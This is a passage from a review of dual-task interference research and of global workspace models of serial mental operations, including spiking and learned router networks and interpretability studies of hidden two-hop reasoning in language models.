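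Sackur and Dehaene found that adding two and comparing with five overlap, which is hard to reconcile with a strict queue. Perhaps such an easy addition leaves the central stage free for part of the time. The overlap may also arise because both operations could use the same digit, whereas the tone and the number compete for entry. The bottleneck also cannot explain the extra time it takes to pass on a result.

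Even for unrelated tasks, the simple formula wrongly predicts that whichever task comes first will take as long as it would alone. At the longest gap, the number task took 756 ms when it came first and 678 ms when it came second, and the tone task took 720 and 518 ms. To fit their data, Sigman and Dehaene had to add a constant, which they suggest reflects preparation for doing the two tasks in a set order.

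### Deciding which task goes first

In a second experiment, reported in *Dynamics of the Central Bottleneck*, Sigman and Dehaene (2006) tested 16 people on the same two tasks. Participants could not know which stimulus would come first, and they could respond in either order. Even when the tone and number appeared together, the two responses came within 150 ms of each other on only 0.8 percent of trials.

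People tended to do the number task first, and did the tone task first half the time when the tone had a head start of about 103 ms. Writing the number as a word reduced this head start by 38 ms, but choosing a number close to 45 had no reliable effect on it. How the number is written affects perception, and its distance from 45 affects the central stage, so the order depends partly on which stimulus gets through perception sooner. Other factors must also matter, because writing the number as a word slowed the number task by 86 ms, more than twice the reduction in the head start.

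Uncertainty about the order also slowed the first response. When the tone task came first, it took an average of 1,142 ms at gaps below 300 ms and 964 ms at longer gaps. When the number task came second, the effect of distance disappeared at short gaps, although difficulty in the central stage should always lengthen the second response.

To account for these results, Sigman and Dehaene added two stages to the model. The first decides which task to do first and takes longer when the stimuli compete. The second disengages from the first task, and the second response has to wait for it even if the second decision is ready. The revised model fits the average response times well, but it has eight fitted parameters, and Sigman and Dehaene say that other models might fit equally well. The first added stage is of interest to workspace theory because it acts as a router, and the experiment suggests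 that routing itself takes up central processing time.

### Late or missed altogether

These experiments locate a bottleneck in the central stage, but they do not show that it is related to conscious access. Evidence linking the two comes from the attentional blink, in which people watching a rapid stream of items for two targets often fail to notice the second if it follows the first within about half a second.

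Marti, Sigman and Dehaene (2011), in *A shared cortical bottleneck underlying Attentional Blink and Psychological Refractory Period*, produced both effects in one experiment. People judged whether a sound was high or low, then pressed a key to show whether a Y or a Z had appeared in a stream of letters shown at ten per second. The target letter came 100, 200, 400 or 900 ms after the sound, and on some trials it was absent. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded brain activity with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head.

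As the gap grew from 100 to 200 ms, the response to the letter became 1.03 ms faster for each extra millisecond, almost exactly as the formula predicts. At the shortest gap, people who responded slowly to the sound on a given trial usually responded slowly to the letter too (r = 0.62), but at the longest gap the correlation was only 0.18. Slow responses to the sound also made people more likely to miss the letter, except at the 900 ms gap.

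In the brain recordings, two waves of activity followed the letter at about 270 and 350 ms, regardless of the first task. Two later waves, which occurred at about 430 and 550 ms when the tasks did not interfere, were delayed when the gap was short. The last wave involved much of the frontal cortex. When people missed the letter, both later waves were sharply reduced. But even a missed Y or Z produced early activity that other letters did not, so the brain had distinguished it as a target.

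Marti and colleagues infer that the letter waits in a sensory store, where it fades. In the formula, the wait for the central stage to become free lasts P1 + C1 − SOA − P2. If the store can hold the letter that long, the letter enters the workspace late; otherwise, it is missed. *Reducing multi-sensor data to a single time course that reveals experimental effects* offers some support from a different analysis of such recordings. The early response to the second target lasted longer when the first task was slow, as expected if this response kept the target available. Marti and colleagues, however, had found no reliable change in the duration of any wave.

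The brain results come from only ten people. Of the 18 with usable behavioural data, the team excluded six because they rarely missed the letter and two because their recordings were noisy, though the behavioural effects were the same in all 18. Trials with no response also counted as misses, although not responding is not quite the same as seeing nothing. *Dual task interference on early perceptual processing* objects that the first task may have been too easy to disturb perception, and reports that a central task can affect early processing of the next stimulus. Its other objection, that people only had to detect the letter, is wrong because they had to tell a Y from a Z.

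Another reading is that the bottleneck lies in choosing a response, not in becoming aware of a stimulus. Marti and colleagues counter with an experiment by Wong, who found both delays and misses when people perceived the first target without responding to it. They also cite their own earlier finding that, when the gap between targets is short, people misjudge when the second target appeared, placing it near the end of the first task's central processing. This suggests that awareness comes late. People may instead have seen the target at once and then forgotten it, or waiting to respond may have distorted their memory of its timing. Both possibilities are hard to rule out, but Wong's result is difficult to explain if only the choice of a response has to wait.

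### Sharing the central stage

The central stage might instead work on both tasks at once, but more slowly on each. Tombu and Jolicoeur proposed such a model, in which tasks share a fixed capacity.

The two models can't be told apart by the delay to the second response, as the earlier example shows. With a gap of 50 ms, only the first task uses the central stage from 150 to 200 ms after the first stimulus. If the tasks then share its capacity equally, the first needs another 300 ms to complete its remaining 150 ms of work. By then the second has also done 150 ms of work, and it finishes the last 50 ms at full speed. Its central stage ends at 550 ms and its response comes at 700 ms, which is 650 ms after its own stimulus. A strict queue gives the same RT2, but the first response then takes 500 ms instead of the 650 ms it takes with equal sharing.

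When the order of the tasks was fixed, the first response did not depend on the gap, which favours a queue. The first response was slower at short gaps when the order was unpredictable, as expected under sharing. Sigman and Dehaene answer that sharing should also magnify the delay caused by a harder central stage. In the example, 50 ms of extra central work in the first task would delay its response by 100 ms at the short gap, because the task would do that work at half speed. They found no such magnification when people compared close numbers.

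Marti and colleagues add that if the two tasks shared capacity, the late brain waves should last longer, but the waves for the second task were only delayed. They concede that the sharing model lets one task take all of the capacity, so a queue is a special case of it. The evidence therefore counts more against equal or nearly equal sharing in these tasks than against the model as a whole. Even unequal sharing would fit poorly with the workspace theory, because two contents would each occupy part of the workspace at the same time.

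Later work complicates both accounts. In *Time-Resolved Decoding of Two Processing Chains during Dual-Task Interference*, Marti, King and Dehaene (2015) combined magnetoencephalography with pattern analysis, which uses the distribution of activity across many sensors to identify the processes under way at each moment. An auditory task and a visual task each set off a separate sequence of brain processes. The two sequences ran in parallel at first, but after about 500 ms they began to interfere with each other. The first task's processes became shorter, while the second's became longer or started later.

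Sharing should have lengthened the first task's processes, so the result contradicts the sharing model. But the serial model, in which tasks queue, doesn't explain how the second task could shorten the first, and Marti, King and Dehaene accept that it is incomplete. The brain seems to end the first task's processing early when another stimulus is waiting, which is more like competition for the workspace than a queue.

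Newer studies still differ on how complete the separation is. Using very fast functional magnetic resonance imaging, Yue and colleagues found that task-specific activity ran serially in a network of frontal and parietal regions that many demanding tasks recruit. Earlier sensory stages ran largely in parallel, according to a summary from Vanderbilt University. This pattern is close to what the workspace theory predicts. However, *Trial-level sequence modeling reveals hidden dynamics of dual-task interference*, which estimates the order of mental operations on individual trials, found that people sometimes finish one task before starting the next and sometimes overlap them. The time of the first response depended on which pattern they used. Averaging over such trials can make a mixture of the two patterns look like a single fixed architecture.

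In *Temporal dynamics of dual-task interference in the brain* (2025), a less artificial study, people judged a tone and then changed lanes in a driving simulator. They changed lanes more slowly when the two tasks were close together, and modeling of the response times suggested that the decision and post-decision stages took longer. Pattern analysis of brain activity also identified the lane-change task less accurately when the gap was short. The lower accuracy doesn't rule out a pure queue, in which the decision is delayed but not weakened, because delays that vary from trial to trial also blur the brain signals when researchers line them up by the stimulus.

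### Waiting by choice

The instructions might cause the delay. Experimenters usually ask people to respond to the first stimulus first, and a careful participant could ensure that order by holding back the second response. In a model by Meyer and Kieras, both central stages run in parallel, and people keep the selected second response in working memory until they have made the first.

Marti and colleagues reply that the Meyer and Kieras model puts the delay too late. If only the response had to wait, awareness of the letter and the related brain activity should have come on time, but the brain waves that distinguished seen from missed letters were late. This is the strongest evidence against the model, though Sigman and Dehaene's own disengagement stage also holds back a second response after its decision is ready. They note that this delay seems to be smaller or absent when people respond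 with, for example, a hand and the voice instead of two hands. Some of the delay may therefore come from coordinating movements rather than from the workspace.

Logan and Gordon propose a different strategy, in which people give priority to one task at a time to avoid attaching the wrong response to a stimulus when there are two stimuli and two responses. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that their data are compatible with this model. It would reduce the workspace theory to the weaker claim that central processing runs one step at a time because the router schedules it that way, not because the workspace can hold only one content. The two views predict different effects of practice. If serial processing is a strategy, people should be able to give it up when the tasks are very different and well practiced.

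### What happens after practice

Experiments have not settled whether practice can eliminate the delay. Schumacher and colleagues reported "virtually perfect time sharing" in 2001, but other studies from around the same time found that the delay persisted. In *Cognitive Capacity Limits Are Remediated by Practice-Induced Plasticity*, one group practised judging a shape and a sound together over several days while a control group practised visual search. The study links the reduction in multitasking costs to changes in the connection between the putamen, a structure deep in the brain, and a frontal area involved in preparing movements.

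A delay can disappear even though the bottleneck remains. If practice shortens the central stage in the worked example from 200 to 50 ms, simultaneous stimuli cause a delay of only 50 ms, and a gap of 50 ms removes it. When the two tasks use different senses, the delay can disappear at every gap. Sigman and Dehaene estimated in 2005 that perceiving a written number takes 150 to 220 ms longer than perceiving a tone. If the tone task comes first and its central stage takes less than 150 ms, that stage will finish before the number has been perceived, so the number task will not be delayed.

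Response times can still reveal a bottleneck if researchers look beyond the average delay. Kamienkowski and colleagues trained people for over 10,000 trials and analysed the full distributions of their response times. According to Marti and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that study, this practice shortened the central stages, but they still ran one after the other. This suggests that the bottleneck is a structural limit rather than a strategy, at least for the trained tasks.

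Marti and colleagues predict that training should not eliminate the delay, but Sigman and Dehaene had earlier allowed that a highly trained task might trigger its response directly, without an accumulation stage. A task that no longer needs the workspace should not have to wait for it. Either outcome is therefore compatible with the workspace theory, unless researchers establish separately whether the practised task still needs conscious access. The disappearance of the delay would be much stronger evidence against a single-content workspace if both tasks still depended on awareness and required a fresh decision on every trial.

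## Models of how one operation's result reaches the next

A bottleneck makes operations wait for each other, but it does not pass one operation's result to the next. In the digit task, the 6 has to get from the adding processor to the comparing one. This requires a store that keeps the 6 after the addition is over, a selection rule that picks comparison as the next operation based on what has happened so far, and gates that control which processors can write to the store and which can read from it. Without gates, the adding processor could read its own 6 back from the store and turn it into an 8.

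Researchers have built several simulated networks with these parts. Because the designers have to specify every part, readers can see how much of the chaining the network produces and how much the designers built in. A working network can't show that the brain works the same way.

### A router without a way back

Ariel Zylberberg, working with Dehaene, Sigman and others, began in 2010 by modelling the gates that control whether a stimulus leads to a response. The network in *The Brain's Router* has about 21,000 model neurons and over 46 million connections. Two chains of sensory areas, one per task, feed a set of router neurons, which drive the neurons that produce responses. Each group of router neurons stands for one pairing of a stimulus with a response, such as "high tone, left key". A group reaches its threshold only with input from both the sensory areas and the task-setting neurons,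 which are active while the task is in force. An irrelevant stimulus can therefore cause strong sensory activity without causing a response.

The task-setting neurons for the two tasks inhibit each other, so only one task controls the router at a time. If the second stimulus arrives early, the higher sensory areas hold a trace of it until the first response resets the network. The simulated delays closely match human delays.

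A mask after the second stimulus makes that stimulus's trace fade faster, so the network can miss it instead of just responding late. With 50 ms between the stimuli, the network responded correctly to the second on 49 percent of trials and not at all on 47 percent. With 500 ms between them, it responded correctly on 90 percent. Making the first stimulus 10 percent stronger shortened the first task and raised correct responses to the second stimulus at 50 ms from 49 to 76 percent.

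The queue is less of an achievement, because the designers built in the inhibition that causes it. They argue that the brain needs such inhibition when two tasks conflict, as in the Stroop test, and may apply it to all tasks. They also suggest a deeper reason, which is that a separate group of neurons for every pairing of stimulus and response would take too many neurons. Just 100 stimuli and 100 responses make 10,000 pairings, so the brain probably represents each pairing as a pattern across shared neurons. Two such patterns active at once would blend and could produce a wrong pairing, so the router would have to handle them in turn. Seriality would then be a consequence of the router's flexibility, but the main simulations don't test this explanation because they use separate groups of neurons.

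The main obstacle to chaining is that information flows through the router only once, from the senses to the muscles. The network could link a 4 directly to the key for "larger", but it would then be using a stored answer without producing the intermediate 6. Chateau-Laurent (2020), in *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons*, also criticizes the network for executing only a single routing command, and adds that its router needs more neurons with every new symbol.

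### Choosing the next operation by a race

In *The human Turing machine*, Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues (2011) proposed a theoretical model in which the result of each step feeds into the next. The model borrows the production, an if-then rule, from computer models of problem solving. At each step, sensory and memory neurons supply evidence in parallel to many productions. Each production has its own accumulator neurons, and these compete until one production wins. The winning production then changes the state of the sensory and memory neurons, and this new state provides the evidence for the next competition.

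In the digit task, a visible 4 and the instruction to add would favour the addition production. Once it has fired, memory contains a 6 and a sign that the addition is done, and both favour the comparison. Each step creates the conditions for the next, so the program needs no central clock or list of instructions to move it forward.

Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues (2013), in *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations*, suppose that the brain chooses internal actions, such as where to attend or what to store, in the same way it chooses eye movements. In experiments on eye movements, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was drifting and looked in that direction. Neurons in a parietal area fired at an increasing rate, which rose more steeply when more of the dots moved together, and the eyes moved when firing reached a fixed level. Direct evidence that the brain chooses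 internal actions this way is scarce because monkeys are hard to train on tasks with many steps.

The race between productions also performs the rounding that Dehaene describes, because the winning production suppresses the others and the network loses most of the evidence it accumulated for them. Large errors still carry over, since a wrong production that wins changes the state as thoroughly as the right one would.

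Strict one-at-a-time selection may be too simple. *Serial, parallel and hierarchical decision making in primates* describes an experiment in which people judged brightness at the forks of a branching path. Their choice at the first fork determined which of the next forks mattered, but they still accumulated evidence for both levels largely in parallel. They worked mostly level by level only when a third level raised the number of decisions to seven. So people can apparently accumulate evidence for at least three simple decisions at once. A single-content workspace is compatible with this only if the accumulation happens in the processors and the results enter the workspace afterwards.

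### Pointers and a neural counter

The 2011 cycle needs a memory that productions can write to and read from. The 2013 paper supplies one in the form of pointers, which are neurons that can attach temporarily to a value. The possible values of a variable, such as the numbers, each have their own neurons. When a pointer and a number neuron are active together, the connection between them strengthens, and the variable has that value. If w is the strength of the connection, then

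dw/dt = (w_max − w)/τ_rise while both are active

dw/dt = −(w − w_base)/τ_decay otherwise

The binding fades within a few hundred milliseconds. If τ_decay is 300 ms, for example, 14 percent of the added strength is left after 600 ms.

This store holds the 6 without any neuron having to keep firing, and no other part of the network receives the value until a production reads it. A production reads the variable by activating its pointer and making the number neurons compete so that only one can stay active. The strengthened connection biases the competition towards the stored value. The production can then copy the value to another variable by activating that variable's pointer, which binds to the same number. It can test whether two variables are equal by activating both pointers and setting the threshold so high that a number neuron fires only if it receives input from both.

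Zylberberg and colleagues used these operations to build a counter. To count from 2 to 6, the network repeats a cycle of five productions:

- PrepareNext reads the current count, 2, and activates a neuron that stands for the transition from 2 to 3.
- IncrementCount silences the number neurons. The transition neuron can then activate the 3, and the count binds to it.
- ClearNext switches off the transition neuron.
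- RetrieveEnd reads the final number, 6, only to refresh its binding before it fades.
- CheckEqual compares the count with the final number. If they differ, PrepareNext fires again. If they are equal, a sixth production, Halt, ends the program.

The designers first tried to combine PrepareNext and IncrementCount in one production. The number neurons and the transition neurons were then active together, and the count advanced uncontrollably. A network that reads a value and overwrites it in the same place has to do the two at different times. The gates keep these steps separate, a role that verbal descriptions of the workspace tend to omit.

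The paper predicts that memory states change every 100 to 250 ms or so. If each production makes one change, each increment in counting would take between 0.5 and 1.25 seconds, which is slower than adults recite numbers. According to Zylberberg and colleagues, practice can build a frequent sequence into the connections of a brain area, so that a production only has to switch it on. Older children who have learned to count in threes would then have a direct link from 4 to 7. "Add two" could be a routine of this kind, in which case the digit task has fewer central steps than its description suggests.

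A second network solves a puzzle in which coloured blocks stand in three columns and must be stacked in one column in a given order. The simulated visual system can find the location of a colour, or the colour at a location. The program compares the target column with the goal from the bottom up and removes the first wrong block and everything above it. It then searches for the next colour required, uncovers that block, moves it to the target column and repeats the process. The network can solve any arrangement in this restricted version of the puzzle.

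In both programs, the result of one step determines what the network does next. After CheckEqual, the network either starts another round or halts, depending on the count, and a wrong colour leads to different moves than a right one. This is the state-dependent selection described in the successive-query criterion.

The counter's designers chose every parameter by hand, assumed the transitions between numbers, and did not address how the brain would learn the productions or their order. They also ran the counter without external noise, so it does not test the argument that thresholds clean up noise, though that argument may well be right.

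### The digit task in a spiking workspace

Whereas the counter passes around only numbers, Chateau-Laurent and colleagues built a network in which different kinds of processors exchange results through a global workspace. Chateau-Laurent's thesis gives the details. The network represents each content, such as "4" or "larger", as a vector of 96 numbers, which it encodes in the joint firing of many model neurons. It has processors for vision, addition, subtraction, comparison and movement. The addition processor is a lookup table with four entries. The last entry wraps around, as in Sackur and Dehaene's experiment, so adding 2 to 8 gives 2. Skipping the addition therefore also leads to the wrong answer for 8.

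Every content that could enter the workspace has a group of neurons there, whose activity g_j follows

dg_j/dt = (1/τ)(u_j + Θ·H(g_j) − Σ_i β_ij g_i)

with g_j never below zero and τ equal to 10 ms. Here u_j is the input from the processors. H(g_j) is 1 if the group is active and 0 otherwise, so an active group excites itself with strength Θ and can persist without input. The last term is inhibition. For competing contents β_ij is 1, but it can be 0 for contents that belong together, such as the sight and the sound of the same cat. A newcomer takes over only if its input exceeds that of the current content by more than Θ. The workspace then broadcasts the winner at full strength, however narrow the victory. Entry is thus all-or-none, as in ignition.

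Each processor has two gates, one for writing to the workspace and one for reading from it. A router sets these gates using production rules. Its mechanism for selecting rules comes from *Symbolic Reasoning in Spiking Neurons* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2010), which models a loop through the cortex, basal ganglia and thalamus. The cortex supplies the information, the basal ganglia select the rule that fits it best, and the thalamus carries out the rule by changing what passes between cortical areas. In the workspace model, the router also has two small memories, one for the current task and one for the last rule it applied.

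When the task is to add two and compare, and the digit is 4, the rules fire in this order:

| Rule | What makes it win | Gate it opens | Workspace content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get Visual | A fixation cross announces the trial | Vision writes | The cross, then 4 |
| Set Add | Get Visual came last, and the task begins with addition | Addition reads | 4 |
| Get Add | Set Add came last, and the adding processor has a result | Addition writes | 6 |
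| Set Compare | Get Add came last, and the task is to add and compare | Comparison reads | 6 |
| Get Compare | Set Compare came last, and the comparing processor has a result | Comparison writes | "larger" |
| Set Motor | Get Compare came last | Movement reads | "larger" |

One connection bypasses the workspace and runs from vision to comparison, so the comparison starts on the 4. Chateau-Laurent added this connection to reproduce the overlap between the two operations in people, so the model's overlap is not independent evidence for the theory.

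The thesis fits the model to the human response times by adjusting four parameters and a fixed delay. After fitting, chaining adds 94 ms in the model and 85 ms in people. Incongruent trials, such as 4 plus two, take longer than other chained trials by 14 ms in the model and 20 ms in people. In the simple comparison, numbers close to five add 15 ms in the model and 36 ms in people. People make more errors on incongruent trials, whereas the model made more on congruent ones, and fitting errors and response times together did not fix this. The human figures are a little uncertain because the data available to Chateau-Laurent did not reproduce Sackur and Dehaene's published analyses, and neither he nor Sackur could find out why.

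More important for the theory, the thesis simulates only the experiment with visible digits and leaves masked digits for later work. People could add or compare masked digits but could not chain the two operations. The model may well fail to chain them too, because its unconscious activity decays quickly, but the thesis does not show this.

In the table, the router's rules after the cross disappears depend on the task, the previous rule and whether a processor has produced something, but not on whether the workspace contains a 4 or a 6. The intermediate result is passed to the next operation without affecting which operation that is. This is enough for a task without branches. The same architecture could include a rule such as "if the result is 8, stop", but Chateau-Laurent did not need one.

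An experiment could distinguish the model from the 2011 proposal. In the proposal, every production causes one of the late brain waves associated with conscious access, so these rules would produce two waves per operation. In the model, only new content entering the workspace causes such a wave, so each operation would produce one.

### How errors add up

Chateau-Laurent also measured how long a chain the network can sustain by having it start at 0 and add one up to 50 times. Performance fell with shorter vectors, which leave less room to keep the symbols apart. The network completed all 50 additions on 82 percent of trials with vectors of 128 numbers, 52 percent with 96, 4 percent with 64, and none with 32.

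If each addition succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, M additions all succeed with probability p^M. A success rate of 82 percent over 50 additions implies 99.6 percent for each addition and about 67 percent over 100 additions. This formula predicted the measured accuracies well (r = 0.96). Chateau-Laurent estimated p from the same accuracies, which makes the fit look better, but the formula could still have fit poorly because p^M has a fixed shape.

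In this network, an addition near the end of the chain is about as reliable as one near the start, as one would expect if the workspace restores each symbol to full strength. If small errors accumulated from step to step, as von Neumann worried they would in long calculations, later additions would be less reliable and accuracy would fall faster than p^M. Long chains still fail because restoring the symbols removes small errors but doesn't correct the occasional wrong symbol.

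To keep the network from taking shortcuts, Chateau-Laurent gave it a separate adding processor for every step, each of which recognised only one number. The result therefore shows that the workspace can carry a symbol through 50 handovers, but not that the network can use the same processor 50 times and keep count.

### A router that learns when to open the gates

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, let the router learn its sequence. They used an ordinary artificial network instead of spiking neurons and trained it to add by repeated counting. The network receives an instruction n, from 1 to 9, and a digit, which is available only at the first step. It must output the last digit of their sum within 20 steps. Its three modules are a visual module for the input, an incrementer that adds one, and a digit module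 for the output.

At each step the router produces three gate values, g_V, g_O and g_D, which are positive and sum to 1. The digit module D, the incrementer O and the workspace w then change as follows:

D = g_D · d_D(w′)

O = o(g_O · w′)

w = g_V · e_V(V) + g_O · O + g_D · e_D(D)

Here w′ is the workspace's content after the previous step, and V is the encoded digit at the first step and zero afterwards. The functions e_V and e_D translate from a module's format into the workspace's format, d_D translates back, and o is the operation, which adds one. A module's gate appears once where the module reads and once where it writes, so the same number controls both.

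To add two to a 4, the router first opens the visual gate, which puts the 4 in the workspace. It then opens the incrementer's gate twice, so that the content becomes 5 and then 6, and finally opens the digit gate to deliver the answer. The comparison with five would need another module.

The workspace in these equations has no memory of its own, so the old content w′ carries over to the new content w only if a module reads it and writes it back. If the router opened the visual gate fully at the second step, the 4 would be lost. The workspace also has no ignition or rounding, so unlike the spiking workspace it does nothing to restore a weakened signal. In the simplest version of the model, a gate value of 0.95 multiplies the signal by 0.95 twice per increment, which leaves about 40 percent of it after nine increments, though the peak would still be in the right place.

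Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built two versions, which differ in how much they designed by hand. In the simpler one, a digit is a list of ten numbers with a single 1, and the incrementer moves the 1 along by one place. They designed these modules by hand and trained only the router, an LSTM, which is a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. They trained it to minimize the error in the answer, averaged over all 20 steps, which rewards answering early. The router learned to call the incrementer n times and gave the right answer for every combination of instruction and digit.

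The other version reads handwritten digits and uses learned modules. The researchers first trained an image encoder, then the translations between images, digits and workspace. To train the incrementer, they replaced the router with the correct sequence of gates. They trained the router only after freezing the incrementer. Accuracy was 90 percent, and the router often kept incrementing after it had delivered the answer. In one example, the workspace then filled with vectors that decode to no recognisable digit. Because the router and the incrementer were trained separately, the experiment doesn't show that they can develop together, as they would have to in a child.

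The researchers compared the workspace model with two standard networks, an LSTM without modules and a small transformer. They left some values of n out of training and tested on those. The workspace model did significantly better in every condition except one, in which training covered 1 to 7 and the test used 8. The standard networks got worse the further the test values lay beyond the training range. Their internal states hardly changed over the 20 steps, which suggests that they recalled answers rather than worked them out. The time the workspace model took to become confident increased in direct proportion to n.

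This is good evidence that the router learned a procedure, but much weaker evidence that a workspace beats a transformer, because the comparison used the version with hand-built modules. The workspace model received a perfect "add one" operation and had to learn only when to use it, while the other models had to learn addition from examples. The transformer also could not write down intermediate sums. The chains were short as well, since n was limited to 9. The longer test chains had only one or a few more increments than those in training, compared with the 50 handovers in the spiking model.

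The router also receives only the instruction n, with no input from the workspace. To stop after n increments, it has to keep count in its own memory, so a quantity the task depends on is stored outside the workspace. If an increment went wrong, the router would not adjust. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen acknowledge this limitation and propose letting the gates depend on the contents of the workspace and the modules. The hand-wired counter of 2013 already worked this way, since it compared its count with the target on every round, but unlike the router's, its program was not learned.

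### Where the program comes from

People can chain the two operations of the digit task in a new order without training. Someone told to "add two, then compare with five" can begin on the next trial, and can switch to subtraction if asked. Dehaene and Naccache think such new combinations require consciousness, so a model of the workspace ought to explain them.

In the spiking model, the router's memory is given a label for the task, and the rules for that label are already in place. Chateau-Laurent notes that the network should instead read the instruction from the screen and route it to that memory itself. Even then, the network could only select among programs that someone had already written. The 2025 router is slightly more flexible, since it can follow an instruction to add a number that was missing from its training. A different order of operations would need new training, and learning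 the first program took 10,000 passes through the training data.

Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that the order of productions could be acquired through reinforcement learning, in which rewards gradually strengthen successful sequences. They also cite an earlier network by Dehaene and Changeux that solved a similar puzzle without a fixed order, by choosing moves according to how far the current position was from the goal. *Strategic Cognitive Sequencing* extends existing models of the brain's learning systems (the prefrontal cortex, basal ganglia, reward system and hippocampus) to the ordering of mental steps. Slow learning of this kind could explain how someone becomes fluent at long division, but not how a single sentence can set up a sequence of gates the person has never used.

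## Intermediate results inside a single pass of a language model

A large language model can carry out a new combination of steps as soon as it reads the instruction, which none of these simulated workspaces can do. Nobody designed an adding processor, a store or a router for it. If it answers "larger" for 4 plus two without writing anything first, it may have computed 6 in one layer and used it in a later one.

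A correct answer doesn't show that the model used an intermediate result, because the model might have found the answer some other way. Researchers have to find the intermediate result, here the 6, inside the model, change it, and check whether the answer changes too.

### Two facts and no written steps

Most of this research uses two-hop questions, which combine two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The intermediate result is 1984. But a model that has often seen her name and "United States" in the same text could guess the answer without working out the year. Yang and colleagues therefore exclude questions whose first and last terms may have appeared together in training.

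*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts to avoid shortcuts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but they could combine an invented fact with one they already knew. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced hidden steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku (described in the explainer *J-Space*, 2026). To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin within a single pass.

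Some newer models do this fairly often. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (early 2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death (86, so radon), and required them to answer immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60 percent of two-hop questions and 34 percent of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 percent. Both models date from 2025, so the best current ones may do better.

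These figures roughly fit the formula that described the spiking network's chains of additions. If a model recalls each fact reliably and each handover between facts succeeds with probability q, its accuracy should be q on two-hop questions, which have one handover, and q² on three-hop questions, which have two. The two models' two-hop accuracies of 60 and 31 percent therefore predict three-hop accuracies of 36 and 10 percent, close to the measured 34 and 7 percent. With only two models, the match may be a coincidence.

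Smaller models struggle even with very simple cases. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes training runs in which models had to follow a link given in the text and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing would be right a third of the time, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better, at about 50 percent. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of background text.

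*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models that know both facts combine them reliably when the second hop is of a kind they encountered in training, and fail otherwise. The order of the layers is a likely explanation. A workspace could call on a processor that knows state capitals at any step, but a transformer runs each layer only once per pass. It may therefore have to store the capital of Texas twice, in early layers for direct questions and again in later layers for questions in which "Texas" emerges only midway through the pass.

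### Reading a vector by the words it could lead to

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, et al., 2026) introduced a more general method for finding intermediate results, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, and applied it to Anthropic's Claude models. A vector in the middle of a model is a list of thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. The J-lens turns it into a ranked list of words by estimating which tokens the vector makes more likely, either immediately or later in the text.

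Let h_ℓ,t be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix that gives the change in each number of the final vector for a tiny change in each number of the earlier one. The J-lens averages this matrix over positions and over a thousand prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ ≥ t

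To read a vector, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then treat the result as if it came from the last layer:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U computes a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At each layer ℓ, every token has its own direction, which is a row of the matrix W_U J_ℓ. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors.

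The averaging separates a concept from its use in any one prompt. In a question about legs, strengthening "spider" makes "8" more likely, but in most other texts it does not. Suppose a direction raises the score of "8" by 1 in five of the thousand prompts, and the score of "spider" by 0.2 in all of them. The averages are 0.005 and 0.2, so the lens decodes the direction as "spider". *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that, to first order, a small step along a token's J-lens vector raises that token's average score more than a step of the same size in any other direction.

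An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and applies W_U directly to a middle layer. It works well near the end of the model but less reliably in earlier layers. Another, the tuned lens, fits a linear map that predicts the model's output from a middle layer, and tends to skip ahead to the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a fitted map captures whatever usually follows from a concept, including results that later layers have yet to compute. The Jacobian measures the effect of a nudge too small to set off that further processing.

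The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together could describe almost any activity in the model. But only a few are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of sums of a small number of J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. Activity in the J-space accounts for at most a tenth of the variance at any layer. Its contents are interpretable only from about 38 to 92 percent of the way through the layers. Before that, the readouts are mostly noise, and afterwards they reflect the model's prediction of the next token.

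### Swapping a spider for an ant

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", and the answer changed to 6.

The replacement alters as little as possible. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". The researchers compute c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V and the two numbers in c measure how much of each vector the residual stream h contains. They then exchange the two numbers and write the difference back:

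h_new = h + V(c_swapped − c)

For example, if h contains 3.0 of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", it contains 0.2 of "spider" and 3.0 of "ant" after the swap. Everything outside these two directions stays the same. The researchers make the swap at every position in the text and let the pass continue.

They repeated this with 50 two-hop questions, picking the replacement at random from the same category. A swap counted as a success only if the model's first choice became the answer that fits the new intermediate result. Swaps succeeded on 54 percent of trials with Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and on 70 percent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The result applies to fairly easy questions, since Sonnet 4.5 normally gets nearly all of them right.

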